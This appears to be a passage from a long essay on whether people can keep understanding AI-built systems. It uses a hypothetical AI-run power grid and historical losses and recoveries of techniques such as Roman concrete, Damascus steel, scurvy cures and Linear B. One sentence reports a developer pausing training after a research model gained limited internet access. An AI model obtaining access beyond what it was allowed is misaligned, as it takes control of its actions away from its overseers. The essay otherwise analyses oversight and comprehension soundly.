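GitHub, the code-hosting company, replaced its software more gradually. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and people reviewed the work throughout. The team replaced one component at a time and put out 135 releases during the rebuild, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The same article warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. The Finnish company missed this too when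 it replaced FixSyst.

According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), no human read all 800,000 lines of the program. At 400 lines an hour, which is a guess at a careful pace, reading it would take 2,000 hours, so four people working full time could have finished before the port did. The obstacle was the cost of four engineers, which is small for Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and would be small for a national grid operator.

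People have less to help them understand code that AI wrote from the start. OpenAI describes a project that began with no human-written code and reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the agents. That is roughly 3,200 lines per engineer per working day, which would have taken eight hours to read at the same 400 lines an hour. In some teams, the people in charge could not have written the code. Danjou, who reports being unable to write Rust, moved a command-line tool to that language.

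Code review used to be one of the main ways that programmers kept up with one another's work. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a 2013 Microsoft study that classified 570 review comments. Only 14% were about defects, and the rest included teaching and sharing context. If an AI takes over reviewing and catches defects just as well, the company's measurements will show no loss, but its engineers will stop learning from the other 86% of comments. In the model, r falls just as d rises. Osmani also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and remarks that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. He helps build a tool that writes code, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

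All these rewrites had help that Lorania would lack. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a fast port needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise systems of several million lines within months, and worries that the boards of banks and government agencies would love to believe it. Bun's port really was fast, but Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. Many old government systems have neither an author who still works there nor tests that anyone trusts.

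### Slowing the change

Companies can freeze software, and some AI developers have stopped for longer than a weekend. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop work on new models under heavy competition, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw the models people were using, so it does not show that a critical service could stop. The pause also lasted only eleven days, in which the team in the example would study about 73 of its 10,000 parts.

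"Stopping" a critical system can mean switching it off or only leaving it unchanged, and the difference matters a great deal. Lorania can't switch off dispatch for 30 months, but it could perhaps freeze the AI, since a frozen program still runs. However, as new solar farms connected and old plants closed, the AI's training would gradually stop matching the country's grid. Attackers would also keep looking for security holes that nobody was allowed to fix. Sumner rejected a one-year freeze for a programming tool. The grid company has no rivals to fear, but its engineers would probably reject a 30-month freeze too.

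The team may not need a complete freeze to catch up. If the company cut the rate of change from 5% of parts a month to 1%, it could still alter 100 parts a month for security and new power stations. The team would then go from understanding 4,000 parts to understanding all 10,000 in about 47 months, compared with 30 under a full freeze. In this example, any rate below 2% eventually leads to full understanding. A cap like this seems a much better policy than a freeze, and the company could justify it without a crisis.

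A freeze too short for people to learn how a system works may still prevent harm in the meantime. During the flash crash, an automatic rule stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. In June 2010, more than three months before they had an explanation for the crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply.

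A system's design also affects how quickly people's knowledge of its parts goes out of date. Suppose 80% of the changes fall on a fifth of the parts. The other 8,000 parts then change at only 1.25% a month, and the team can keep up with them by studying 100 parts a month. It can use the rest of its time to study 100 parts a month from the fast-changing fifth, where it will understand about 500 at any time. The team then understands 8,500 parts instead of 4,000, with the same staff and the same number of changes. An engineer would want the essential parts to be among the slow ones. A tangled design reduces understanding. If every change also makes people's knowledge of two neighbouring parts out of date, the effective rate is about 15% a month and the team ends up understanding only about 1,300 parts.

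Good records of each change also help. If a clear note lets people relearn a changed part in a quarter of the time, keeping up with the whole system takes only 125 parts' worth of study a month, and the team in the example could reach full understanding in about six and a half years. GitHub's practice of replacing one component at a time makes such notes easier to write. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved another of its AI products from Python to Rust while people were using it, an approach that also makes the notes easier to write. Both cases suggest that a company can replace a running system in pieces that people could study, if the company chose to give them time.

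AI can speed up the study too, as long as people can check its explanations, but the same tools also speed up the changes. If AI doubles the number of parts people can study and multiplies the changes by eight, as with the code at Anthropic, the number of parts people understand falls from 4,000 to 1,000. Because understanding depends only on the ratio of study to change, a company could hold its engineers' understanding steady by spending enough of its AI budget on explaining the system to keep pace with the changes, though nothing in the market rewards it for doing so.

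### Does knowledge of one AI model carry over to the next?

So far the model assumes that most parts survive from one month to the next. Retraining a neural network may alter every part at once. If Lorania retrains its AI every three months and nothing the engineers know carries over, they study 600 parts and start again, so they never understand more than 6% of it. If some of their findings survive each retraining, they do better:

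| Share of findings that survive each retraining | Parts understood just before the next one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 600 |
| 50% | 1,200 |
| 80% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 6,000 |
| 94% | 10,000 |

Almost everything depends on this share, and the gap between 80% and 94% matters more than the gap between 0% and 80%.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of a small language model trained from different random starting values. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other copies that consistently responded to the same text. A catalogue of one copy's neurons would therefore be nearly useless for understanding another.

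More general findings last longer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed how several models did simple tasks during training. The components doing a given job sometimes changed, but the method stayed much the same. When developers adjust an existing model instead of training a new one, even the components can stay the same. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how a model tracks which object is in which box, and found that it still used the same mechanism after further training had made it better at the task.

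So Lorania's engineers would probably keep far more of their knowledge if the company updated the old network instead of training a new one. They would also do better to learn the AI's methods than to learn what each neuron does. But all three studies used small models and simple tasks. A change of design can also overturn even general findings, as it did when Cammarata's improvements made the last layer of an old image model readable.

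People's practical sense of what AI can do goes out of date even faster. A contributor to the Rust Project thinks that anyone who has not worked seriously with the best models in the past two or three months is probably relying on outdated information. That is one programmer's impression, and it concerns skill in using AI rather than knowledge of how it works. If it is right, a regulator that takes five months to write a report would probably be relying on outdated information by the time it finished.

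Lorania could measure the share itself. Before each retraining, the engineers would write down a few hundred predictions about what the AI does and why, then test them on the new version. One prediction might be that the AI will run the northern gas plant whenever one of the two northern lines is out of service. If 95% of the predictions still held, people could keep up at the present pace. If half of them failed, the company would have to retrain less often or hire many more engineers, and it would know this years before a failure made the question urgent.

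## Lost techniques recovered by later societies

If Lorania's engineers fell behind for long enough, a later generation might have to work out dispatch from whatever remained. Optimists can point to similar recoveries by modern researchers, who have explained much about Roman concrete, forged convincing Damascus blades and reconstructed a good part of an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, all without a living teacher. These cases bear on two of the pessimists' premises, that the experts will be gone and that the records will be useless without the system. The recoveries are also less complete than popular accounts suggest.

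### The step missing from the Roman texts

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash, water and lumps of rock to make a concrete that set even under water. Some of their harbour works still stand in the sea. Large-scale use of the concrete faded after the western empire fell in the fifth century, probably because nobody was still paying for such harbours or shipping ash across the Mediterranean to build them.

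Much of the knowledge of Roman concrete survived along with the structures. The American Ceramic Society's *High-tech methods confirm Pliny the Elder's observations* quotes Pliny's statement that concrete in the sea becomes a single mass of stone and grows stronger every day. The architect Vitruvius listed the ingredients, and engineers never quite forgot them. In the 1750s John Smeaton used Italian volcanic ash in the mortar of the Eddystone lighthouse, off the English coast. But people had lost part of the procedure. Vitruvius wrote that the lime should be "extinguished", and most readers took this to mean that builders soaked it in water before adding the ash.

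Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, found evidence that the builders of a city wall near Rome added quicklime, the dry and highly reactive form of lime, straight to their mortar mix. The mortar contained white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had often attributed to poor burning or careless mixing, but the lumps' chemistry and cracks suggested quicklime. Quicklime heats up when it meets water, to more than 200°C in places, and some lumps survive. When a crack later reaches a lump, water can dissolve some of the calcium and redeposit it as a mineral that fills the crack. The researchers tested this by running water through half-millimetre cracks in modern concrete. Within 30 days, the flow had stopped in the sample made with quicklime but not in the one made without it.

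A building site at Pompeii, buried by Vesuvius in 79 CE, supplied more direct evidence of how Romans mixed concrete. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes a heap of quicklime and volcanic ash that workers had already mixed dry, close to an unfinished wall of matching material. The workers seem to have used soaked lime too, for repairs and finishing. According to Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture*, it is hard to tell how widespread the dry method was. Vitruvius may not have been wrong, either. He used another word for soaking lime for plaster, so "extinguished" could include lime that builders wetted together with the other ingredients.

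These findings don't settle the recipe for harbour concrete, because both sets of samples came from dry land. Marie Jackson, a geologist who has studied the marine concrete for years, told the University of Utah in 2017 that the recipe was "completely lost" and that she had not found the exact mixing method. The self-healing test used ordinary Portland cement as its main binder, so researchers have recovered a useful principle and applied it to a different product. Builders had little reason to wait for the full recipe because they had Portland cement, which Joseph Aspdin invented in 1824, according to ZME Science. World Cement's *Editorial comment* notes that Roman concrete is weaker under compression and takes time to gain its strength from seawater.

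### Recipes that worked for unknown reasons

Smiths forged Damascus swords from small cakes of Indian steel, called wootz, and the blades had a swirling pattern of light and dark. They stopped making the best ones in about 1750. In *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch trace the pattern to bands of tiny, hard particles of iron carbide. The particles line up during forging only if the steel contains traces of certain other elements, especially vanadium. Forty parts per million of vanadium is enough, or about a tenth of a gram in a 2.3-kilogram cake. Six of the seven genuine old blades they analysed had at least that much, and the seventh had enough manganese to produce the same effect.

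No smith could have known this, because a cake with vanadium looks exactly like one without it. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the Indian ore with the right impurities ran out or became inaccessible. The technique then stopped working, so masters had no reason to teach it, and when similar ore turned up later, nobody remembered how to use it. The theory fits the blades, but Verhoeven and colleagues lacked the data on the old ore deposits needed to test it.

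Verhoeven, a metallurgist, and Pendray, a bladesmith, made blades matching old Damascus steel in the 1990s, partly by luck, because the iron they bought came from a Canadian ore that happens to contain vanadium. Phosphorus also made the steel cakes crack under the hammer. In *Damascus Steel Revisited*, Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues describe solving this by baking each cake in iron scale for 10 to 12 hours, until it had a skin of nearly pure iron. A half-forged old bar from an Indian armoury turned out to have had the same treatment.

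Whether Verhoeven and colleagues were the first to reproduce Damascus steel depends on what counts as reproducing it. *Wootz Steel* dates the first European replication to 1821, and *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) credits the Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov with another later in the century. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that modern smiths could not reproduce the blades from any of the earlier published methods. If a replication counts even when later smiths cannot repeat it from the published method, Europeans were copying the steel almost as soon as the craft died out.

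The mechanism behind the bands is still a hypothesis with at least one rival, but smiths can now vary the recipe on purpose. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* reports that Spencer Sandison, for example, uses niobium instead of vanadium. By the definition of comprehension used for Lorania, he understands the steel better than the old masters, who could follow the recipe but could not find the fault when it stopped working.

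Scurvy killed enormous numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sick sailors six different treatments, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely after 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships. Nobody knew about vitamin C at the time, and many doctors wrongly believed that the acid in the fruit cured the disease.

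In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which are more acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Processing and storage destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages so much that sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875 and 1876, although it carried lime juice. Some doctors concluded that the juice had never been much use and blamed scurvy on tainted tinned meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men still suffered from scurvy in Antarctica in the early 1900s.

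Scientists began to recover the cure for scurvy in 1907, again with some luck. Two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying another disease and chose guinea pigs, one of the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. The animals developed scurvy, which gave scientists a quick way to test foods. By 1918, Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London had shown that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice against scurvy. Chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s.

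The scurvy case is probably the closest to Lorania's situation, because better technology concealed the failure of a safeguard for years. Lorania's grid company might keep a manual for running a reduced grid by telephone and revise it every decade to save money. If the AI never failed, nobody would find out which revision had removed an essential step.

### A calculator in 82 pieces, and a weapon in none

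In 1901 divers brought up a corroded lump of bronze from a shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. It was the remains of a geared machine, built no later than the first century BCE, that predicted eclipses and the positions of the sun and moon. Nothing comparable is known for at least a thousand years afterward, according to Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer*. Simpler geared calendars did exist in the Byzantine Empire, so the craft may have declined rather than disappeared all at once.

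About a third of the Antikythera mechanism survives, in 82 fragments. The philologist Albert Rehm recognised it as an astronomical calculator in about 1905, but corrosion hid the gears and much of the writing. X-ray scans in 2005 allowed researchers to work out the back. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the front, largely from inscriptions and from marks where parts had once been attached.

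Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus goes through 720 cycles relative to the sun in 1,151 years. No one could build that ratio into a compact machine, because 1,151 is prime and would need a gear with 1,151 teeth. The scans revealed the number 462 in the inscription about Venus, from which Freeth and colleagues inferred a ratio of 289 cycles in 462 years. The two ratios agree to within a few parts in a million, but small gears can produce the second because 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. Freeth and colleagues then looked for similar ratios for the other planets.

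One reconstruction of the Antikythera Mechanism has 69 gears, 34 of them at the front, where nearly everything is missing. It matches the surviving evidence, but its designers say they cannot claim it is a replica. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) proposes other lost gears, which would have reminded the user to move the calendar ring by one day every four years. It is also uncertain whether the machine ran well. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) simulated it with the manufacturing errors that an earlier researcher had measured in the scans. With those errors, it would probably have jammed before the sun pointer had moved through four months. Szigety and Arenas doubt that anyone would build something so elaborate that didn't work, and suspect that the measurements exaggerate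 the original errors.

Clockmakers had been cutting better gears for centuries before anyone solved this puzzle, so the research recovered some history but no practical ability. It succeeded because researchers had an object to check each idea against.

Byzantine ships used Greek fire, a burning liquid sprayed through metal tubes, against Arab fleets from the 670s. The emperors guarded it closely, and in the tenth century Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners. Bulgarian forces captured 36 of the tubes and a quantity of the liquid in 812 but seem not to have used them. The Byzantines had probably lost the weapon by 1204, since no account mentions it in the defence of Constantinople against the crusaders that year. Secrecy may have contributed to the loss, because it meant that very few people knew the whole process. The empire may also have lost access to the right crude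 oil.

The historian John Haldon and his colleagues have built a pump that throws a long jet of burning oil and fits the old descriptions of Greek fire well. They have shown one way the weapon could have worked, but no sample of the original survives, so nobody can tell whether it did work that way.

### Sixteen migrants with kayaks

Among these cases, only the Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-western Greenland badly needed the techniques they had lost. When European explorers met them in the 1810s, the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows or fish spears. Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* reports that they could not hunt caribou or travel by sea, so they spent the summers on land, living partly on food stored in spring. Visitors counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s.

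Explorers noted the absence of these things too early for the usual explanation, which is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make them. An earlier epidemic could be responsible, but nobody recorded one. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) gives new dates for a kayak found in the region in 1921 that suggest people there were still using kayaks until fairly shortly before contact. A group of about 100 would also be very small by the standards of Henrich's model of Tasmania.

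The Inughuit of Greenland recovered lost techniques from migrants led by Qillarsuaq, a shaman who fled southern Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, after a murder in the early 1840s. *Living in an oasis* reports that his party joined the Inughuit in the early 1860s. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Qitdlarssuaq* puts the party at about 50, but *Introducing the North Water* counts only about 16 arrivals. One of the migrants, still alive in 1903, told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon, which were plentiful but which nobody there had known how to catch.

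Qillarsuaq left again after about six years, but the Inughuit kept the skills. This recovery was much faster than any other case here. The Inughuit had one teacher for about every six people, and the teachers had used these tools all their lives. But in at least 40 years before the teachers came, nobody had reinvented the fish spear, even though people were hungry and salmon were plentiful.

### The losses that nobody counts

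Famous recoveries are poor evidence of how often societies recover lost techniques, because of survivorship bias. People can recover a lost technique only if something remains to show that it existed, and historians cannot count the techniques that left no trace. Suppose societies lost 100 techniques, 20 of them left a useful object or text, and researchers recovered 15 of those 20. Historians who knew of only the 20 would calculate a recovery rate of 75%, although the true rate was 15%.

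The Antikythera mechanism shows how survivorship bias distorts the record of lost techniques. Scientific American notes that without the one wreck that preserved it, historians would have believed no such machine could have existed at the time. There may have been others, since people often melted down old bronze. Steel, bronze and concrete also last far better than wood, skin and spoken instructions, so kayaks rarely survive in the ground. The same bias makes Roman builders look better than they were, because their worst concrete has not survived.

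There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody calls a technique lost when people relearn it within a few years, as the Finnish accountants did when they worked out how to do without FixSyst. The famous cases therefore leave out both the hopeless losses and the easy recoveries, so they cannot be used to estimate Lorania's chances. They do show that recovery without teachers is possible, and what helped when it happened.

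### Would a world run by AI have any outsiders?

Most of the recoveries came from people who could do without the thing they were studying. In several cases a substitute had arrived long before:

| Technique | Fell out of use | When something else did the job | Recovery of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman harbour concrete | after the 400s | 1824 at the latest | partial, and still incomplete |
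| Damascus blades | about 1750 to 1850 | before the loss, with other steels and guns | 1990s, or from 1821 on a looser standard |
| Antikythera-style gearing | unknown | 1300s, with astronomical clocks | back solved after 2005, front uncertain |
| Greek fire | probably by 1204 | gunpowder weapons, from the 1300s | never confirmed |
| Effective juice against scurvy | 1860s | fresh food, where sailors could get it | 1907 to the 1930s |
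| Inughuit kayaks | before the 1810s | never | 1860s |

The substitutes support the optimists' argument that a country can replace a system without understanding it. But the long gaps were bearable only because essential services such as water supply didn't depend on Damascus swords. Pendray lost only a cake of steel if one cracked, whereas Lorania's engineers might have to experiment on a grid that was keeping hospitals open, or work without a functioning grid.

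The researchers also had laboratories that did not depend on the lost technique. Verhoeven used modern steelworks equipment to find the vanadium, and Freeth's team used X-ray scanners. If AI ran everything, the equivalent laboratories would probably run on AI too, and a general AI failure would leave people with much less to work with than Verhoeven had.

Lorania might relearn lost skills from someone like Qillarsuaq in a neighbouring country, but if the whole world lost them, there would be no neighbour to learn from. Isolation may be especially dangerous for specialised societies. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses a model to argue that dividing knowledge among specialist groups lets a society know more but also makes it more likely to lose some of that knowledge. It gives the Norse settlement in Greenland as a possible example. The settlement had at most several thousand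 people, which may have been too few to keep up their specialist skills once contact with other Norse populations dwindled. It had disappeared by about 1500, for reasons that historians still dispute. A world economy with billions of people would have a similar weakness if only a handful of them still worked as dispatchers.

Scurvy is the best evidence that a society can recover lost knowledge without outside help. European scientists rediscovered the cure within about 50 years of losing it. But the loss was narrow, and it happened in a society whose medicine and chemistry were improving quickly and whose researchers did their own thinking.

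An AI-run society's greatest advantage may be that it would leave far better records than Rome did. The old records failed mainly because their writers didn't know what mattered. A smith could not have recorded the vanadium in his steel because he didn't know about it, and "lime juice" in a list of naval stores might have meant lemon or lime. Automatic logs capture much that nobody thought important, so a future engineer could search twenty years of Loranian voltages for a cause that no dispatcher had suspected. She would still need to be able to read the logs, and even modern archives have not always been enough. At least one nuclear weapons programme has lost the knowledge of how to make one of its own materials.

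Objects helped as much as texts in these cases, and researchers sometimes had to destroy the objects to study them. In the 1920s the collector Henri Moser gave a metallurgist four swords and two daggers to cut up, and Verhoeven's team was still learning from the remains more than seventy years later. Lorania could similarly store several complete copies of each version of its dispatch AI, with machines to run them, so that later engineers could take one apart without worrying about breaking it.

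## Writing and administration after the fall of the Bronze Age palaces

Within a few decades of 1200 BC, Greece's Bronze Age palaces burned down, the officials who ran them disappeared, and people stopped using the script in which those officials had kept their accounts. Centuries later, Greeks were writing again in an alphabet borrowed from abroad. Greece lost much more than the societies that lost Damascus steel or the cure for scurvy, which each lost a single piece of knowledge but kept their governments and schools. Because Greece's experts vanished together with the institutions that trained them, this is probably the closest historical parallel to the pessimists' fourth premise.

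### What the scribes recorded

Archaeologists call the Greeks of this period Mycenaeans, after the citadel of Mycenae. The Mycenaeans adapted their script, Linear B, from an older one on Crete. In *Learning to Spell in Linear B*, Judson (2022) counts 87 signs for syllables and about 150 for goods, animals and people. The syllable signs suited Greek badly. Each ended in a vowel, so a scribe had to spell *tripos*, a tripod, as ti-ri-po. One set of signs also served for the sounds k, kh and g.

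Scribes scratched Linear B signs into damp clay. About 6,000 of these records survive, almost all from palaces (Waal, 2024, *Closing the Gap*). *The Organization of Scribal Administration at Pylos* (Palaima, 1982) describes a clay label that still bears the marks of a wicker basket. The basket held tablets about monthly rations for women in one of the two provinces of Pylos, a kingdom in south-western Greece. Other tablets list wheels, armour, leather workers and perfumed oil, but nobody has found a letter, contract or poem in Linear B.

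Officials kept the tablets for no more than a year. Some survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay, so they cover only the last months before each fire.

### A profession of a few dozen people

Scholars count the scribes by their handwriting, comparing the number, order, shape and position of the strokes in each sign. In *Scribal Organization and Palatial Activity*, Palaima (1984) estimates conservatively that 32 people wrote the 1,107 tablets then known from Pylos. For Knossos, the great palace on Crete, he cites Jean-Pierre Olivier's estimate of 100 scribes for 3,369 tablets. Both estimates give about 34 tablets per scribe. Some recent counts of the Pylos scribes are closer to 40. Firth and Melena (2016) note in *The secondary scribes of Knossos* that Olivier's list for Knossos has 41 major and 25 secondary scribes. His estimate of 100 presumably allows for people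 he could not identify.

These are minimum figures, since they leave out anyone whose tablets did not survive. Palaima (2004) counts only about 300 tablets from the next three sites, Thebes, Mycenae and Tiryns, which is too few to show how many scribes worked across Greece. But spelling and layout were uniform from one palace to another, which suggests a small profession with strict training. Palaima (1987) makes this argument in *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* and also gives some points in favour of wider literacy.

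Because several palaces used the script, it could have survived the loss of any one of them. However, the remaining palaces all fell within a few decades, and every scribe seems to have depended on the same kind of employer. Greece seems to have lost all its experts at once, which would also be the worst kind of shock for Lorania's grid.

### Why the script went with the palaces

The archaeologist Eric Cline, who wrote *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), blames the collapse on a combination of drought, famine, invasion, disease and earthquakes, and thinks the lower classes probably rebelled in places. In Digital Hammurabi's *The Survival of Civilization*, an interview about the book, he cites an estimate that the population of mainland Greece fell from 600,000 in the 13th century BC to 330,000 in the 11th, through death and migration.

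Some scribes must have outlived their palaces. A 25-year-old who escaped the fire at Pylos in about 1180 BC could have taught apprentices for another 30 years. But Linear B, as far as anyone can tell, was mainly useful for running a palace, and no palace was left to issue rations or count wheels. An apprentice would have spent years learning a skill that nobody would pay for. The script would have died with the last people who knew it, even without another disaster.

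### When did Greeks start writing again?

The Phoenicians, who lived mostly in what is now Lebanon, wrote with an alphabet that had letters only for consonants. Greeks borrowed it and added vowels, on the usual view in or shortly before the 8th century BC. The first certain Greek inscriptions date from the Late Geometric pottery period, traditionally about 760–700 BC. *The early history of the Greek alphabet* (2016) argues that Greeks invented the vowels only once, perhaps at Methone, a northern port where they traded with Phoenicians. In this account, Greeks had no writing in the 9th century but were using it casually, including for jokes, by 725 BC.

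Newer evidence suggests that the pottery is older. *Radiocarbon dating the Greek Protogeometric and Geometric periods* (Gimatzidis and Weninger, 2020) reports 21 radiocarbon dates on animal bones from Sindos, in northern Greece, that push the start of Late Geometric back by about a century, to around 870 BC. Bones from the island of Andros also suggest an earlier chronology, although the date for the start of the period there rests on one measurement. According to *Towards an Absolute Chronology for the Aegean Iron Age*, dates from three sites further south fit the traditional chronology better. But they concern an 11th-century BC change in pottery, so they can't settle the date of the alphabet.

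Waal goes further and argues that Greeks adopted the alphabet in or before the 11th century BC, and at first wrote it only on materials that rot, such as papyrus, leather and wood. Her best evidence is the direction of early Greek inscriptions, which run either way or change direction with each line, like much older Semitic inscriptions. Phoenicians had settled on writing from right to left by the 11th century. If Greeks learned to write in the 8th century, they must have ignored their teachers' practice and happened to choose one that the Phoenicians had given up some 300 years before. Waal also counts 33 local versions of the early Greek alphabet, which all share the vowels but differ in other ways, and doubts that so many could have developed in a few decades.

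The main weakness of this theory is that it requires every early text to have perished, though that is possible. No written records survive from Cyprus between about 950 BC and the 8th century, yet people there must have kept writing, because the later script descends from the earlier one. The alphabet now seems at least as likely to have reached Greece in the 9th century as in the 8th, and an 11th-century arrival is plausible but unproven. *From Aleph to Alpha*, a Leiden University project led by Waal, is due to examine the question until 2031.

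The gap in Greek writing lasted roughly 440 years on the traditional dates, 330 on the Sindos dates, and 200 or less on Waal's. Even if the gap was that short, the new script came from Semitic writers rather than from anyone who remembered Linear B.

### What came back, and what Ventris recovered

Greeks used the alphabet for kinds of writing not found in any surviving Linear B text. A cup from Ischia, an island off Italy, bears a promise in verse that whoever drinks from it will fall in love. People also scratched their names on pots and rude remarks on rocks. *Early Greek Alphabetic Writing* (Kotsonas, 2022) covers almost 300 inscribed objects from about 750–600 BC, mostly pottery. Greeks may also have kept accounts on papyrus or wood that has not survived. With only about two dozen letters, the alphabet was also much easier to learn than Linear B.

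The palace administration never returned. The *wanax*, or king, disappeared, and *basileus*, the title of a lesser official, became the word for a king. Even without the palaces, people still spoke Greek and worshipped Zeus, Hera and Poseidon. According to Science News' review, *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, Greeks also developed their pottery, houses and burial customs from Mycenaean ones.

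Nobody could read Linear B again until 1952, when Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered it. The American classicist Alice Kober had already noticed that some words came in sets with the same beginning and different endings, as in Latin. Patterns like these showed which signs probably shared a consonant or a vowel. Ventris used them to arrange the signs in a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, before he knew how any of them sounded. He then guessed that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were the names of local towns, such as Knossos (ko-no-so). Each sign he guessed correctly gave him the consonant for its row and the vowel for its column. When he filled in the rest, many of the words turned out to be Greek, which he had not expected.

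In 1953, archaeologists tested Ventris's values on a tablet he had not used, which they had dug up at Pylos the year before. The word for tripod appeared beside drawings of tripods, and the words beside drawings of pots with three or four handles also matched the pictures.

Ventris deciphered Linear B without a teacher or a bilingual text, partly because people had never stopped speaking Greek and some towns had kept their names. Scholars still can't read the older Cretan script, Linear A, even though it shares many signs with Linear B, because they don't know the language it records.

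Historians can now read the tablets, but have not learned from them how to run a palace. No certain school texts survive, so Judson has to infer how scribes were trained from the spellings they chose. One scribe at Pylos used two different signs for the same sound in neighbouring words, which fits her view that teachers taught several acceptable spellings. Similarly, historians can read how much grain a group of women received, but have to infer why the women received that amount and who could have changed it.

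### Places that kept writing

Cline compares how eight societies came through the same crisis. He scores each society on features such as its administration, economy and writing, giving two points for each feature it kept, one for each it partly kept, and none for each it lost. He also considers how well each society adapted, and sorts them into five categories. He calls the ranking a gut reaction and invites specialists to change his mind.

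| Society | Writing after about 1200 BC | Government | Cline's category (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | continued, with a gap in the surviving records | new towns and governments | 1 |
| Assyria and Babylonia | continued | continued | 2 |
| Egypt | continued | continued, at times under three or four rival kings | 3 |
| Mycenaean Greece | none survives for centuries | lost | 4 |
| Hittites of Anatolia | ended at home, continued in northern Syria | lost, except in smaller successor states | 5 |

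The number of writers may explain part of the difference, but nobody has counts for Egypt or Assyria comparable to those from Pylos. People in the Near East also wrote for many purposes, which may matter more. Waal lists letters, loans, wills, contracts and school exercises. A merchant still needs loan records after a palace burns down, and so has a reason to pay someone who can write them.

Cyprus fits this explanation. The earliest text in its later script is on a spit for roasting meat, from a tomb at Palaepaphos, as Palaima (1991) notes in *The Advent of the Greek Alphabet on Cyprus*. The spit bears a Greek man's name, and archaeologists usually date it to the 11th or 10th century BC. Greek speakers on Cyprus were therefore writing their own language in a period from which no writing survives in Greece.

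Waal also thinks Mycenaeans wrote Linear B on palm leaves as well as clay, because the clay tablets are leaf-shaped and the rounded signs would have been easier to draw than to scratch. Mycenaean rulers also exchanged messages with the Hittite king. If they used Linear B for letters and other everyday purposes, the script disappeared despite its wide range of uses. Other scholars think people wrote it only on clay.

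Contact with literate neighbours doesn't explain much of the difference either. In *Visible Writing*, Sherratt points out that archaeologists no longer believe Greece was cut off from the east before 800 BC, which makes the alphabet's late arrival puzzling. Greeks could apparently have learned to write from foreigners much earlier, so if the traditional dates are even roughly right, they lacked a reason to learn.

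The Hittites may be the most useful comparison. They kept large, varied archives and corresponded with Egypt and Babylonia, yet their cuneiform writing ended with their empire. In northern Syria, where smaller Hittite kingdoms survived, people kept carving inscriptions in another script the empire had used. Writing seems to have lasted where somebody with money still wanted it. In Assyria and Egypt, that person was the king, whose survival may have owed more to the Tigris, the Euphrates and the Nile than to his scribes. Five cases from a single crisis can't prove this, but they suggest that Lorania should worry less about how many dispatchers it has than about whether anyone would still employ them if the grid company collapsed.

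### Recovery, or a replacement from abroad?

Optimists can say that Greece lost its government, its writing and almost half its people, yet a few centuries later Greeks wrote down Homer's epics and created the first democracies. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) concludes that such a collapse is survivable, even though he insists that the Mycenaean political system ended completely. Pessimists can reply that the recovery took some four centuries and depended on foreigners who had never stopped writing. The recovery was also only partial, because Greeks could write again but could not read the old records or run the old administration.

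The pessimists describe what happened more accurately. But the length of the gap is a poor measure of how hard it was to relearn writing, since a motivated adult can learn an alphabet in weeks. Greeks in small farming communities probably went without writing for so long because they had little use for it. Lorania would want its electricity back the same day, and would presumably try much harder to restore it. The Greek case does suggest that a loss can also last because people adapt to life without a system until hardly anyone wants it back.

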